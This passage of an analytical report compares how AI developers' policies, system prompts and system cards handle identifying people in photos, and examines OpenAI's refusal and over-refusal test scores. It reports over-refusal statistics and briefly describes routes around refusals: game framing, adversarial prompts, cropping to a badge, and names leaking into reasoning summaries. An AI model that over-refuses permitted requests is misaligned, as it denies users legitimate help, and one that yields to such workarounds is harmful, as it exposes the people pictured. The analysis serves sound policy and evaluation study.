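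The rule also covers requests that replace some of the details but still describe the same character. A similar rule for photographs would apply when the banner, the logo and the stage together point to one speaker, and would not depend on a face. The character rule is meant to prevent copying of protected designs, and Claude may say Sonic's name while declining. But it shows that a developer can write an instruction about what clues identify in combination without listing every clue.

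### Developer documentation

Companies that use Claude through the API do not get the app's system prompt, but they have a technical guide to sending it images. The guide, Anthropic's *Vision*, lists among Claude's limitations that it "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". An earlier version said that Claude could not be used to "identify (i.e., name) people in images". The new wording is simpler but means much the same, because the old wording already defined identifying as naming.

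This general rule has no triggering condition and does not mention faces, so read literally, it covers a photo of the speaker from behind with her name printed on her jacket. The face-blind clause would have applied to that photo only if someone else's face was also visible. However, the guide covers only naming, while the face-blind clause also ruled out hints and confirmations, which don't require the model to produce a name.

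The guide refers readers to Anthropic's usage policy, but the policy does not contain this rule, so Anthropic seems to hold the model to a stricter standard than its customers. A customer's app may comply with the policy if it uses other software to read a name off a badge and then passes the name to Claude, even though Claude itself is supposed to refuse to supply the name.

"Cannot" and "refuses" also mean different things. The guide's other limitations include real weaknesses, such as miscounting small objects and misreading blurry pictures. A refusal, by contrast, is the developer's choice, and a customer who reads only "cannot" might conclude that Claude is unable to recognise anyone.

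The guide lists Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 among its supported models and makes no exceptions for any model. Fable 5.1's published prompt contains no instruction to refuse, so if the guide is accurate, the refusal must come from training, an unpublished instruction or an automated safeguard.

In Opus 5's prompt, Anthropic tells the model to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". If Opus 5 followed only this instruction, it would in effect apply a purpose-based rule and often supply names that the guide says Claude refuses to give.

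The guide also describes features that affect how much Claude can learn from a photo. Claude does not receive an image's metadata, so it cannot use location coordinates or a name that a camera or an editor saved in the file. Newer models receive the picture in more detail. When a user uploads a photo 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high, older models work with a copy 1,456 pixels wide, while models from Claude 4.7 onwards get one 2,576 pixels wide. A badge 100 pixels across in the original shrinks to about 38 pixels in the first copy and 67 in the second, and the larger size could make an otherwise blurred name readable.

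API customers can also send up to 600 images in one request to most models, although limits on total request size may lower that number. Several photos of one person reveal more than a single photo, so a rule that covers only faces would leave out more as the image limit rises. The guide's general rule avoids this problem because it applies however the model arrives at the name.

Amazon's documentation for its own Nova models describes a similar refusal but applies it to documents and videos as well as images. Documents often print names next to faces, so a literal reading would stop a Nova model from saying who appears in a conference programme, even when a caption under each portrait names the person. Amazon may have meant only that its models will not work out a name that the document leaves out. Videos offer more evidence of identity than photographs, such as a person's gait, what others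 call her, or a brief caption, and Amazon's wording does not distinguish this evidence from her face.

### Refusals in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's system cards describe how its models respond when a user asks who is in a picture. According to the 2023 card for GPT-4V, the model refuses to say who someone in a photo is or whether two photos show the same person.

A refusal to compare photos prevents a form of identification that a ban on naming would miss. Suppose a user has a snapshot of a stranger and a profile picture with a name under it. If the model says the two faces match, the user learns the stranger's name without the model stating it. Someone with a conference programme full of portraits could ask the model to compare the snapshot with each speaker in turn. Anthropic's current guide does not clearly cover such comparisons, since the model would not be naming anyone. The face-blind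 clause did, because it barred Claude from implying that it could use facial features "to identify any unique individual".

A user might ask whether the same woman appears in two photos when her face is hidden but her tattoo is visible. The refusal OpenAI describes applies to the conclusion that the two people are the same, regardless of which part of the picture supports it.

The system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, describes training them to refuse to identify a person "based on an image". The rule is general on its natural reading, because it covers anything in the image, including a badge or the banner behind a speaker. It is harder to apply when the model can search the web, as o3 can. If the model reads the banner, finds the conference programme and takes the speaker's name from there, the name comes from a web page, but the model found that page because of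 the image. OpenAI's service terms, which ban assisting with identification, cover this case more clearly.

These phrases can't be read as closely as a contract, because a model does not use its system card when it answers. During training, developers show a model examples or reward some answers over others, and what it learns depends on which requests they chose and how they judged the replies. If OpenAI's training examples were mostly portraits of celebrities, o3 could reliably refuse to identify celebrities but still read out the name on a stranger's badge, even if the card's summary implies otherwise. The cards also report how often the models gave acceptable answers in OpenAI's own tests, but those scores depend on which photos OpenAI used.

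Training has an advantage over a system prompt because a learned refusal stays with the model when another company builds on it. Anthropic's clause reached only the users of its own apps. But training is also harder for outsiders to inspect. Anyone can compare the published prompts for Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7 and see that a paragraph is missing, while a change in training has no comparable public record unless the developer describes it.

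### Voices and quotations

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, can listen to speech. Its system card describes a rule on identifying speakers that explicitly depends on the method. The model should refuse to identify someone from their voice, but it may attribute a famous quotation that it hears.

If a stranger recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the model can answer that the words are Abraham Lincoln's, because it uses only the words and would give the same answer if the user had typed them. If a celebrity reads out a shopping list, the model should refuse to name the speaker, because it could do so only by recognising the voice.

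In the Lincoln example, the model names an author and reveals nothing about the person speaking. In an archive recording of Martin Luther King Jr. giving his most famous speech, the author and the speaker are the same person, so attributing the speech to King also tells the user whose voice is on the recording. The rule allows this answer because the words are enough to identify him, but it would forbid naming him from the sound of his voice alone.

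When a model answers "King," an observer cannot tell whether it used the words or the voice. But a tester can separate these cues more easily than those in a famous photograph, by playing one recording of an actor reading the speech and another of King saying something ordinary. A model that follows the rule would attribute the speech to King in the first and refuse to name the speaker in the second.

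Under a rule of the same kind for photographs, the model would ignore the speaker's face but could read her badge. OpenAI's image rules do not make this distinction. A badge also differs from a famous quotation as evidence, because it names the particular person in the photograph, who may be unknown outside her profession, whereas someone who asks who wrote a quotation usually wants to know about a public text.

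## Which wordings leave contextual routes open?

A rule limited to faces and bodies still lets a model name someone from a badge, a shirt number or an event banner. A general rule forbids this when the user asks who a pictured person is, but it may not cover a user who asks what the badge says or asks the model to confirm or deny a suggested name. These differences come from four drafting choices: what triggers the rule, which methods of identification it covers, what output it forbids, and whether the user's purpose matters. Applying seven published wordings to the same eight requests shows the effect of each choice.

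### The eight requests

In every case, a private user uploads photos taken some weeks ago and gives no reason for asking. Nobody in the photos has agreed to be identified.

1. **Famous face.** An actor poses against a plain background, and the user asks who it is.
2. **Name badge.** A woman whose face is visible wears a legible badge, and the user asks who she is.
3. **Shirt number.** A footballer faces the camera with a number on his shirt. The user says which match it was and asks for his name.
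4. **Tattoo.** A man's head is out of the frame but his tattoo is visible, and the user asks who he is.
5. **Banner and search.** A speaker without a badge stands under a conference banner. The user asks a model with web search who she is.
6. **Confirmation.** The user uploads a portrait, offers a name and asks whether it is right.
7. **Comparison.** The user uploads two portraits and asks whether they show the same person.
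8. **House.** A man stands with his back to the camera outside a private house that a model could recognise from street-level pictures. The user asks who he is.

Three of the wordings are rules for customers: OpenAI's usage policies, Anthropic's usage policy, and Microsoft's 2025 clause on identification from faces and other characteristics, as it applies to Azure customers without special approval. The other four concern the model's own behaviour: Claude's 2024 system prompt, Anthropic's current vision guide, Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* for its Nova models, and the list of refusals in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023).

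| Request | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy | Azure clause | Claude's 2024 prompt | Anthropic's vision guide | Amazon's guide | GPT-4V card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous face | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Name badge | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Shirt number | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
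| Tattoo | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Banner and search | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Confirmation | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Comparison | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden |
| House | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

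These verdicts are one reading of the words' ordinary meaning, and the developers may read their own rules differently. "Allowed" means only that nothing in that document forbids a direct answer. The table does not cover how the models behave in practice.

### The trigger

Claude's 2024 prompt applied only when a human face appeared somewhere in the image. The photos of the tattoo and the house show no face, so Claude could respond normally, and both verdicts are "allowed". If a neighbour had been looking out of a window of the house, the prompt would have barred Claude from naming anyone in the picture, including the man with his back turned. A rule like this would give the least protection to people who hide their faces on purpose, such as protesters who ask a photographer to stand behind them.

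OpenAI chose a wider trigger for GPT-4V, describing the refusals as applying to prompts that contain "images of people", which covers a headless torso and a man seen from behind. Anthropic's and Amazon's guides have no separate trigger, but they refer to people or individuals "in images", so they also apply only when a person is in the picture.

If a user crops a photo to a person's badge and asks what it says, the image no longer shows a face or body, and none of the four wordings about model behaviour clearly applies. Amazon recommends cropping to the relevant part of an image when the text in it is too small for the model to read. This is sensible advice for receipts and street signs, and Amazon presumably did not have badges in mind. To close this gap, a developer would have to stop the model from reading names on any badge, including a lost one that somebody wants to return.

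Microsoft's older code for Azure banned identification based on media containing people's faces. That wording would change three of the Azure verdicts from allowed to forbidden: the badge, the shirt number and the banner. Microsoft may not have seen the phrase as any broader than a ban on facial recognition. Elsewhere in the code, it put a nearly identical ban on using "media containing people's faces" under the heading "Facial recognition by U.S. police", although that ban applied to every user.

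A trigger can also be too narrow. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* discussed a clause barring police worldwide from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings. The article suggested that police outside the United States might still be free to use fixed cameras, or to process footage later at the station, though it called this speculation. The clause alone does leave that gap, but the code's general ban on identifying people from their faces closes it for any police force without an exemption, because that ban has no condition about cameras or timing.

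### The method

Microsoft's current clause depends on the evidence the model would use, not on a trigger of this kind. It forbids the three requests that would require the model to rely on a face, and allows four in which the evidence is a badge, a number, a banner or a building.

The tattoo is hard to classify. Someone asked to list a man's physical characteristics might well mention his tattoos, so the clause could cover them. But Microsoft's phrase matches European law's definition of biometric data, and its examples, faces and voices, are features of the body itself, not things added to it. A tattoo that spells out a name is closer to a badge. Anthropic's policy refers to biometric data instead of physical characteristics, and a tattoo fits that narrower term less well, so the table marks it as allowed there.

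Anthropic's treatment of a famous face is unclear for a different reason. It may have meant to rule out facial recognition in general, or only when it misuses private data or is used to track someone. The narrower reading might not cover a user who asks for an actor's name, since the user isn't tracking him and his face is hardly private. The same doubt applies to confirming a name or comparing two portraits, because both would require the model to use the faces.

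A few words about method can change a rule's scope. Microsoft's ban on US police using its Azure OpenAI service applies to use "for facial recognition purposes". According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*, a company spokesperson said that an earlier update had left those words out by mistake. If the rest of the clause was the same, that version would have barred police departments from using the service for any purpose, including drafting press releases. Microsoft corrected it to match its policy on facial recognition.

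OpenAI could have made its identification rule for GPT-4V depend on the evidence too, as it did for other questions about people. It trained the model to refuse "ungrounded inferences", which it defines as conclusions that the information in the image or text does not justify. One of its examples is the question "what job does she have?" about a photo that gives no indication of her job. If the woman's jacket carried an employer's logo and a job title, the inference would be grounded. OpenAI lists identity separately and makes no exception for well-supported answers, so the natural reading is that the model should refuse to name her even when a badge shows her name.

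As with a famous photograph, outsiders can't tell whether a model that names the footballer used his number or his face. The table marks this request as allowed under the Azure clause because the number would be enough to identify him. To be sure of complying, a customer could cover the faces before sending the photo, so that the model had only the evidence the clause allows.

### Names, hints and confirmations

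Four kinds of output can help a user find out who someone is: a name, a hint, a confirmation, and a search query the model sends for the user. Most of the wordings mention only some of these.

If a rule forbids naming people, it can be unclear what counts as naming someone. Suppose a user asks what the badge on a woman's jacket says, rather than who she is, and the model replies that it reads "Maria Keller". This could count as identifying her, because the user now has her name, or as only copying text, because the model hasn't said the badge is hers. Anthropic advises customers to make sure that important text in an image is legible, so it clearly expects Claude to read text. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide defined "identify" as "name", which doesn't settle whether transcribing a name counts.

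Claude's 2024 prompt has the same problem. One of its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024), was to reply like someone "unable to recognize any humans from images". Such a person could read out the badge or look up the footballer's number, but the prompt also banned naming anyone, which suggests Claude should not give the name. The GPT-4V card is the easiest to apply to a question about the badge's text because OpenAI describes identity requests as ones in which the user asks who a person is. By that definition, a request to read the badge is not an identity request, even though the answer would contain the same name.

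General rules are therefore strict about evidence, but their application depends on how the user phrases the question. "Who is this player?" is about a person in a photo, while "Who wore number 10 in that match?" is about football and can be answered without one. A developer could remove some of the doubt by stating whether the model may read out a name printed in the picture. OpenAI made a comparable choice for speech when it let GPT-4o attribute a famous quotation but not identify a voice.

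Of the seven wordings, only Claude's 2024 prompt expressly rules out hints about who someone is. The others leave room for them. OpenAI has GPT-4V refuse questions about identity but does not list location among its refusals. A user could ask where the house in the photo is, get the address and look up the owner in public records. OpenAI recognised that working out locations could expose people who do not want to be found, but judged the risk lower because the model could usually get no further than the city. That reason is weaker now because newer models can often give a usable address, as Luo and colleagues found with GPT-5.

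Confirming a name is different because the user has already supplied it. Anthropic's guide states that Claude refuses to name people, but a reply of "yes" contains no name, so the table marks the guide as unclear. Amazon's guide is easier to interpret because it rules out requests to "identify or name" people, and "identify" would be redundant if it meant only naming. Telling a user that the name is right seems to be a plain case of identifying someone. Microsoft explicitly covers confirmation by forbidding customers to "identify or verify" identities from faces.

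OpenAI's examples for GPT-4V include comparing two photos but not confirming a name. A comparison normally reveals less than a confirmation, because the user learns only that the faces match and may still not know the person's name. If the model must refuse the comparison, confirming the name would be odd.

It is less certain whether Amazon's wording covers comparisons. Matching two photos of a stranger doesn't reveal who she is, so the model may not have identified anyone. If one photo comes from a profile page with a name on it, the match has the same effect as naming her. Anthropic's guide leaves more doubt because it presents comparison as an ordinary use. It explains that Claude can see every image from earlier in a conversation, and gives "Are these similar to the first two?" as a follow-up question that works. Asking whether the same woman appears in both is only slightly more specific.

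### Searches

The table marks the banner request based on the model's reply. All four wordings about model behaviour forbid a reply that names the speaker, but they differ on what the model may do before it replies.

Suppose Claude searches for the conference programme and finds the speaker's name, but declines to give it to the user. It may have complied with Anthropic's guide, but it has sent a description of her to a search engine, and if the app displays the results, the user can open the programme and read her name. The name could also appear in the summary of the model's reasoning that some products show beside the answer. Neither the guide nor the 2024 prompt mentions searches or reasoning summaries.

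Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 make such a search more likely. Anthropic tells the model to use a tool that could supply information missing from a request before asking the user, and to search again if the first results don't contain what it needs. A name left out of the request is missing information of this kind. Anthropic wrote these instructions for everyday tasks and probably expected the model's training to prevent it from identifying people. Still, a model that followed both the prompt and the guide exactly would look for the speaker's name and then withhold what it found.

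Wording that covers the task, not just the answer, avoids this result. Amazon states that Nova models "will refuse to perform such tasks", and searching for the speaker's name is part of the task. The GPT-4V card describes refusing the request itself, so a model that followed it would refuse before searching.

The usage policies can also cover the search, but only if they forbid that kind of identification. Microsoft applies its restrictions to applications that take actions on their own, and Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools and browsers. A customer who used an agent to find a woman in order to harass her would therefore break Anthropic's policy even if the agent never reported a name, but a customer who used the same agent to fill in a caption would not.

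### Whether purpose can replace the other choices

A rule based on the user's purpose does not need to list badges, tattoos or searches. If the user in each of the eight requests added that he wanted to find the person and frighten them, every verdict in the three policy columns would become "forbidden". OpenAI bars using its services for threats, intimidation and harassment. Anthropic similarly bars intimidating or harassing individuals, and its harassment rule, unlike its clause on unmasking people, does not require the target to have acted anonymously. Microsoft forbids unlawful stalking and harassment. None of these rules depends on how the user finds the person, so they would also cover hints, confirmations and methods nobody has thought of yet.

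The weakness is that the model often cannot tell why the user is asking. OpenAI sampled prompts from an early trial of GPT-4V in 2023 and found that 20% asked for general explanations or descriptions, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" A conference organiser and a stalker can upload the same photo and ask "who is this?", and if the model asks for a reason, the stalker can claim to be the organiser.

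A photo may provide some evidence of why the user wants a name, but usually not much. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask for a name means harm, and that these people are ten times as likely as the others to upload a picture of someone outside a house. Such a picture would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. A model that refused every such request would turn away about 100 harmless users for each harmful one, but if it answered them all, it would help the people it most needed to stop. A series of questions about when the person in the photo leaves home would be much stronger evidence, but the user may ask for the name first.

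It is also unclear how two of the policies apply to the photo of the house when the user states no purpose. A name linked to a home address is more sensitive than a name on a conference programme. OpenAI forbids distributing private information without authorisation, and Anthropic's ban on misusing private information includes non-public contact details. But the owner's name may already be in a public register, and the user has asked only for a name. If the man is only a visitor, a search based on the house would give the user the wrong name.

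Purpose-based wording works better in contracts than in instructions to a model, because a developer can get much more information about a customer than one message gives a model. When OpenAI considers an exception to its usage policies, it reviews the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Microsoft's 2024 code barred customers from exceeding the uses they had described when they applied for access. A developer can also close an account later, when a pattern of requests or a complaint reveals what the customer was doing. By then the user already has the name of the person in the image, so closing the account deters abuse more than it prevents it.

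A user's purpose can also change after the model identifies someone. A user may want a name for a caption and later use it to send abusive messages. Those messages would violate a purpose-based rule if the user wrote them with the model's help, but the user's purpose was innocent when the model identified the person.

### When one developer gives two answers

Documents from the same company can differ on the badge request. Anthropic's policy allows it, but its guide does not. OpenAI's usage policies also allow it, but its separate service terms, read literally, would forbid all eight requests. A customer who relied on the first column of the table would therefore be badly misled about the contract as a whole.

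Two descriptions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet conflict in the case of the tattoo. The earlier version of Anthropic's guide, whose sample code calls that model, described it as refusing to name people in images. The model's 2024 prompt told it to respond normally when no face was visible. Training could have made the model refuse anyway, but a reader of both documents would not know whether to expect a refusal.

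Part of the explanation is that developers can make a model more cautious than their rules for customers require. Microsoft says it may limit how its services respond to topics such as probing for personal data, even when the code of conduct does not prohibit them. OpenAI's model was supposed to refuse the request about the famous actor, but the company was still unsure whether it should. At the end of the GPT-4V card, OpenAI asks whether models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing from their images, and describes its refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect".

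A refusal can still restrict the user indirectly. Anthropic prohibits intentionally bypassing the restrictions built into its products without permission, and OpenAI prohibits circumventing its safeguards. Asking Claude once for the name on the badge breaks no clause in Anthropic's policy. But if Claude refuses and the user then tricks it into answering, the trick may break the policy even though the identification itself did not. Cropping the photo to the badge and asking what it says is a less clear case, because a user might do the same just to make the text easier to read.

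## What do developers' own tests measure?

In 2023 and 2025, OpenAI published scores for identifying people in photographs. Its models refused almost every plain request to name someone. But most of the photo sets OpenAI named in 2023 came from research on faces, and it did not describe the 2025 photos, so neither set of scores shows how often a model names someone from a badge, a banner or a web search. For several later models, OpenAI reported other image tests but no identification score.

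### Photographs of faces

For GPT-4V, OpenAI tested requests to identify celebrities, public servants and politicians, and people it classed as semi-private or private. It took the photos of public figures from three public datasets: CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces; a second celebrity set, from research on matching frontal and profile views of the same face; and photos of members of Congress, from a study of gender bias in image recognition. For semi-private and private people, it used pictures of employees. OpenAI found that it could steer the model to refuse more than 98% of the requests and reduce its accuracy to 0%.

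A portrait cropped close to the head leaves little room for a badge or a banner. Some of the celebrity photos may have shown a film poster in the background, and some employees may have worn company passes, but OpenAI does not report what else was visible. The result is good evidence that GPT-4V usually refused to identify people by their faces, but much weaker evidence about whether it would name the conference speaker, whose name it could read off her badge.

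OpenAI also used two tasks to measure how well GPT-4V could tell people apart. In one, the model received a reference picture and had to find the same person among one or more other pictures. In the other, it had to name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture. The model can match pictures of someone it has never encountered, such as an employee with no public profile, because the matching task doesn't require a name. Neither task measures how much the model relied on the face and how much on the rest of the picture.

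In a separate privacy test, OpenAI checked whether the model could identify locations. It used public datasets, including one of images from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street scene is, and looked at broad answers such as the name of the city. Neither test directly covers finding the conference speaker through the banner, since the model would have to recognise the event and then work out who spoke there.

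OpenAI also hired outside experts to look for problems, a practice known as red teaming. Its analysis of their findings covers scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping and ungrounded inferences, disinformation, hateful content, and weaknesses in how the model handles images, but not the identification of people. OpenAI chose these areas because the experts' feedback on them was especially useful, so some experts may still have tried to get the model to name people.

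OpenAI used its sample of early users' prompts to refine its evaluations, but it did not report whether this led it to add ordinary snapshots to the face datasets.

### Refusal rate and accuracy

The refusal rate is the percentage of risky requests that the model declines. OpenAI measured GPT-4V's accuracy as how often the model picked the right answer from five options.

A model that recognised nobody and guessed every time would get about 20% right on a five-option question. GPT-4V's accuracy of 0% is therefore what one would expect from a model that declines to choose, not from one that simply fails to recognise people. If a model refused 98% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, its accuracy would be 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%, which rounds to zero. The accuracy figure adds little to the refusal rate, and it doesn't show how many people GPT-4V could have named if a prompt had overcome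 its refusals. Tömekçe and colleagues later overcame such refusals for questions about personal attributes by presenting the questions as a game.

The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. If the model replies that it can't identify the woman but that her badge reads "Maria Keller", a grader (the person or model that marks each reply) could reasonably record a refusal, although the user now has the name. OpenAI checked the style of refusals for some other requests and accepted only concise ones. After further training, GPT-4V refused every request for an ungrounded inference, but only 50% of its replies met the style standard, up from 7.5%. OpenAI published no such figure for identification, so some of the refusals behind the 98% may have been long and contained details.

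### Adversarial prompts

In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) split its identification test into non-adversarial and adversarial prompts and included o1, an earlier reasoning model, for comparison.

| Prompts | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adversarial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The scores are most naturally read as shares of acceptable replies. On that reading, o3 failed on about 5 adversarial prompts in 100, o4-mini on 12 and o1 on 23. A failure did not necessarily reveal anyone's identity, because a model that confidently gives the wrong name also breaks a rule against identifying people. OpenAI published no accuracy figure this time.

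OpenAI does not explain what made a prompt adversarial or state whether the photos contained contextual cues, so readers can't tell whether the test measured contextual identification. If the prompts were adversarial because the photos contained cues such as a legible badge, o3's score of 0.95 would be strong evidence that it follows a general rule. If they all paired a celebrity portrait with a verbal trick, such as claiming to be the person's sister or asking for initials instead of a name, the score would have almost no bearing on contextual identification.

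OpenAI also does not say whether the models could search the web during the test. If they could not, the test would miss cases where a model reads the banner and then looks up the conference programme.

A name can also appear in the summary of a model's reasoning. OpenAI (2024) had already recognised in the o1 system card that these summaries can contain forbidden content. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran its standard test of disallowed content on the summaries as well as the answers. The summaries scored 0.95, while o3's answers scored at least 0.98 in every category. OpenAI gave no summary score for identification. A model could therefore refuse to name a person in an image in its answer but still name them in the summary, and the identification scores would not necessarily reflect this.

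The card also leaves out the number of prompts, which makes it harder to judge whether the differences between models are due to chance. If each model was tested on 100 adversarial prompts, chance could fairly easily produce a gap like the one between o3 and o4-mini, but would be unlikely to produce the one between o3 and o1. A model that passes all n prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 100 prompts that is 3%, which could mean many failures for a popular chatbot, since many thousands of people may ask it who is in a photo.

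### Image tests since mid-2025

The image tests changed with OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes a model that browses websites and carries out multi-step research. OpenAI wrote new tests for this model that combine text and images. They cover hate, extremism, illicit behaviour, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but not identifying people.

OpenAI used the same tests in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and again on GPT-5.1. It was still using them in September 2026, when its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra generally did better than its predecessor.

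| System card | Date | Results on identifying people in photos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | September 2023 | More than 98% refusals, 0% accuracy |
| o1 | December 2024 | No section on identification |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 1 for both models on non-adversarial prompts, 0.95 and 0.88 on adversarial ones |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | None among the image tests |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None among the image tests |
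| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None among the image tests |

OpenAI doesn't explain why the identification scores are missing. The easier half of the test may have stopped being informative, since three models in a row had scored 1. OpenAI gave that reason in the card for ChatGPT agent for its plan to soon stop publishing an older set of text prompts. But it doesn't explain the missing scores for the adversarial half, on which o4-mini still failed about one time in eight. OpenAI may also run the test privately. The scores from April 2025 describe models that people can no longer use in their original form, since OpenAI now labels the system in the card reporting those scores as out of production.

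OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a different privacy test, which measured whether it refused tasks that invade privacy. It scored 98.5%. OpenAI had decided that the agent should not research or infer personal data online when people have "high expectations of privacy" about it. This test is closer to the banner request than any face dataset is, because the agent would be gathering details from several websites. But the rule depends on how sensitive the information is, so helping to find a speaker's published name might not count as a failure. The man outside the private house would have a better claim to privacy. OpenAI does not say whether any of the tasks started from a photo.

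OpenAI also trained GPT-5 differently from its earlier models, which learned either to help fully or to refuse. It trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, which help as much as the safety rules allow. If asked who the speaker is, a model trained this way might describe the talk and suggest contacting the organisers, but leave out her name. A test that counts only refusals as successes would fail this reply even though it doesn't identify her, while a test that checks the reply's content would pass it.

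Scores from different years don't reliably show a trend. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare results across system cards directly. The rise from 98% for GPT-4V to a perfect score for o3 could come from a better model or an easier set of photos.

### The marking rule

In a hypothetical test, a tester shows a model 100 photographs and asks who is in each one. The model refuses 90 times, names six people from a badge or an event, and names four from their faces.

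| Reply | Number | Face-specific marking rule | General marking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 90 | Pass | Pass |
| Names someone from a badge or event | 6 | Pass | Fail |
| Names someone from the face | 4 | Fail | Fail |
| **Score** | **100** | **96** | **90** |

The replies are the same in both columns, but the failure rate is two and a half times as high under the general rule. A purpose-based rule would pass all 100 replies if none of the requests revealed a harmful purpose. A reader can't tell from "96%" or "90%" how the model behaved without knowing the grader's instructions.

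The choice of photos can hide this difference. If the tester had cropped every picture to the face, the model would have had no badges or events to work from. Assuming it refused in those six cases, it would score 96 under either marking rule. A high score on a face dataset, such as GPT-4V's, therefore does not show whether a model learned to refuse all identification or only identification from faces.

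For o3's tests of disallowed content, OpenAI used an automatic grader to check whether each reply violated its policy. If the identification test worked the same way, the score depends on which policy the grader was given, since OpenAI's usage policies and service terms differ on the badge. The system card's refusal rule is general, which suggests that the grading rule was too, but OpenAI has not published the grader's instructions.

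Answers are also harder to grade under a face-specific rule, because a model might recognise a face and then cite the badge as its reason. If the grader in the invented example wrongly credited three of the four face-based answers to badges, the score would rise from 96 to 99. This mistake can't happen under a general rule, because any answer that names the person fails.

To apply a face-specific rule properly, a tester could show the model several versions of each photo, including one with the badge blank, one with a box over the face, and one with both hidden. If the model named the speaker only when the badge was legible, it probably got her name from the badge. If it still named her with the badge blank, it had used her face or something else in the picture, and the version with both hidden would help show which. OpenAI doesn't mention any such comparison in its descriptions of its identification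 tests.

In one of its tests, though, the evidence does matter, because the grader has to consider what was visible in the photo to decide whether an inference is ungrounded. On the adversarial version of this test, o3 scored 0.92 and o1 scored 0.82. A face-specific identification test would need a similar judgement about each photo.

Automatic graders make mistakes. When OpenAI had people check the grader that looks for factual errors in GPT-5's answers, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and thought the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Agreement on identification would probably be higher, at least under a general rule, because spotting a name is easier than checking a fact, but OpenAI has published no comparable check for identification.

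Human testers may not share a marking rule either. OpenAI showed outside experts replies that GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini had given to images, without saying which model wrote which, and asked them to pick the least safe. The experts generally considered o3 and o4-mini safer than o1. But each expert decided what "safe" meant, and OpenAI published only an overall ranking. An expert who saw nothing wrong with reading a badge would have ranked the models differently from one who objected to it.

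### Measuring over-refusal

A model that refused every request about every image would get a perfect score on all the identification tests described so far. To catch this, a tester needs a second set of requests that the rule permits, and a second score for how many of them the model answers. Over-refusal means refusing one of these. In its cards for o1 and o3, OpenAI calls the two scores "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse":

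not_unsafe = 1 − (replies that break the rule / forbidden requests)

not_overrefuse = permitted requests answered / permitted requests

A model that refuses every request gets 1 for safety and 0 for answering harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests for the o1 system card, which combined text with images, the model with the higher safety score also refused more harmless requests. GPT-4o scored 0.99 for safety and o1 scored 0.96, but GPT-4o answered only 48% of the harmless requests, while o1 answered 96%. OpenAI's breakdown of the safety scores covers sexual content and self-harm, so these figures don't show how either model handled questions about identity.

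Something similar happened when o3, instead of GPT-4o, decided whether to pass a user's request to OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI found that the safety score rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.98, but the score for answering permitted requests fell from 0.86 to 0.55.

Results from text prompts suggest that privacy rules may make models prone to refusing harmless requests. XSTest is a public set of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o answered 92.4% of them overall, but only 44% of those labelled "Privacy: fictional". o1 answered 68% in that category. Both models answered nearly all the questions labelled "Privacy: public". GPT-4o may have learned to be cautious about personal details without learning that fictional characters have no privacy to protect.

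A tester can also count unnecessary refusals as errors in a single score, though that score then mixes two kinds of failure. OpenAI did this when it tested ChatGPT agent for social bias with multiple-choice questions, and found that mistaken refusals caused most of the agent's wrong answers on questions where the text contained the answer. For Astra, OpenAI instead plotted safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests, and reported an improvement on both over earlier models. It has published neither an over-refusal score nor a chart of this kind for identification, so o3's perfect result on plain requests does not show how often the model refuses unnecessarily.

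To produce such a score, a tester would first have to decide whether reading a badge is a forbidden or a permitted request. In the invented example, suppose 36 of the 100 photos showed a badge or an event that was enough to identify the person. The model named six of these people and refused to name the other 30. Under a general rule, all 30 refusals are correct, and the tester would need other requests, such as describing someone's clothes, to serve as the permitted ones.

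The same 30 refusals are mistakes under a face-specific rule. The model answered only 6 of 36 permitted requests, so it scores 0.17 for not_overrefuse. The other 64 photos are the forbidden requests, and the model broke the rule on four, so it scores 0.94 for not_unsafe, compared with 0.96 when all 100 photos were marked together.

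## What have outside testers found?

Outside testers have found that a model can refuse to name someone in its answer but still give the name in its reasoning summary, and that some developers' models refuse far more often than others. It is much less clear whether the models that do name people rely on the face or on contextual cues, because the tests that record refusals have not compared the same photo with and without the face, or with and without those cues.

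### A small test of Claude Opus 4.6

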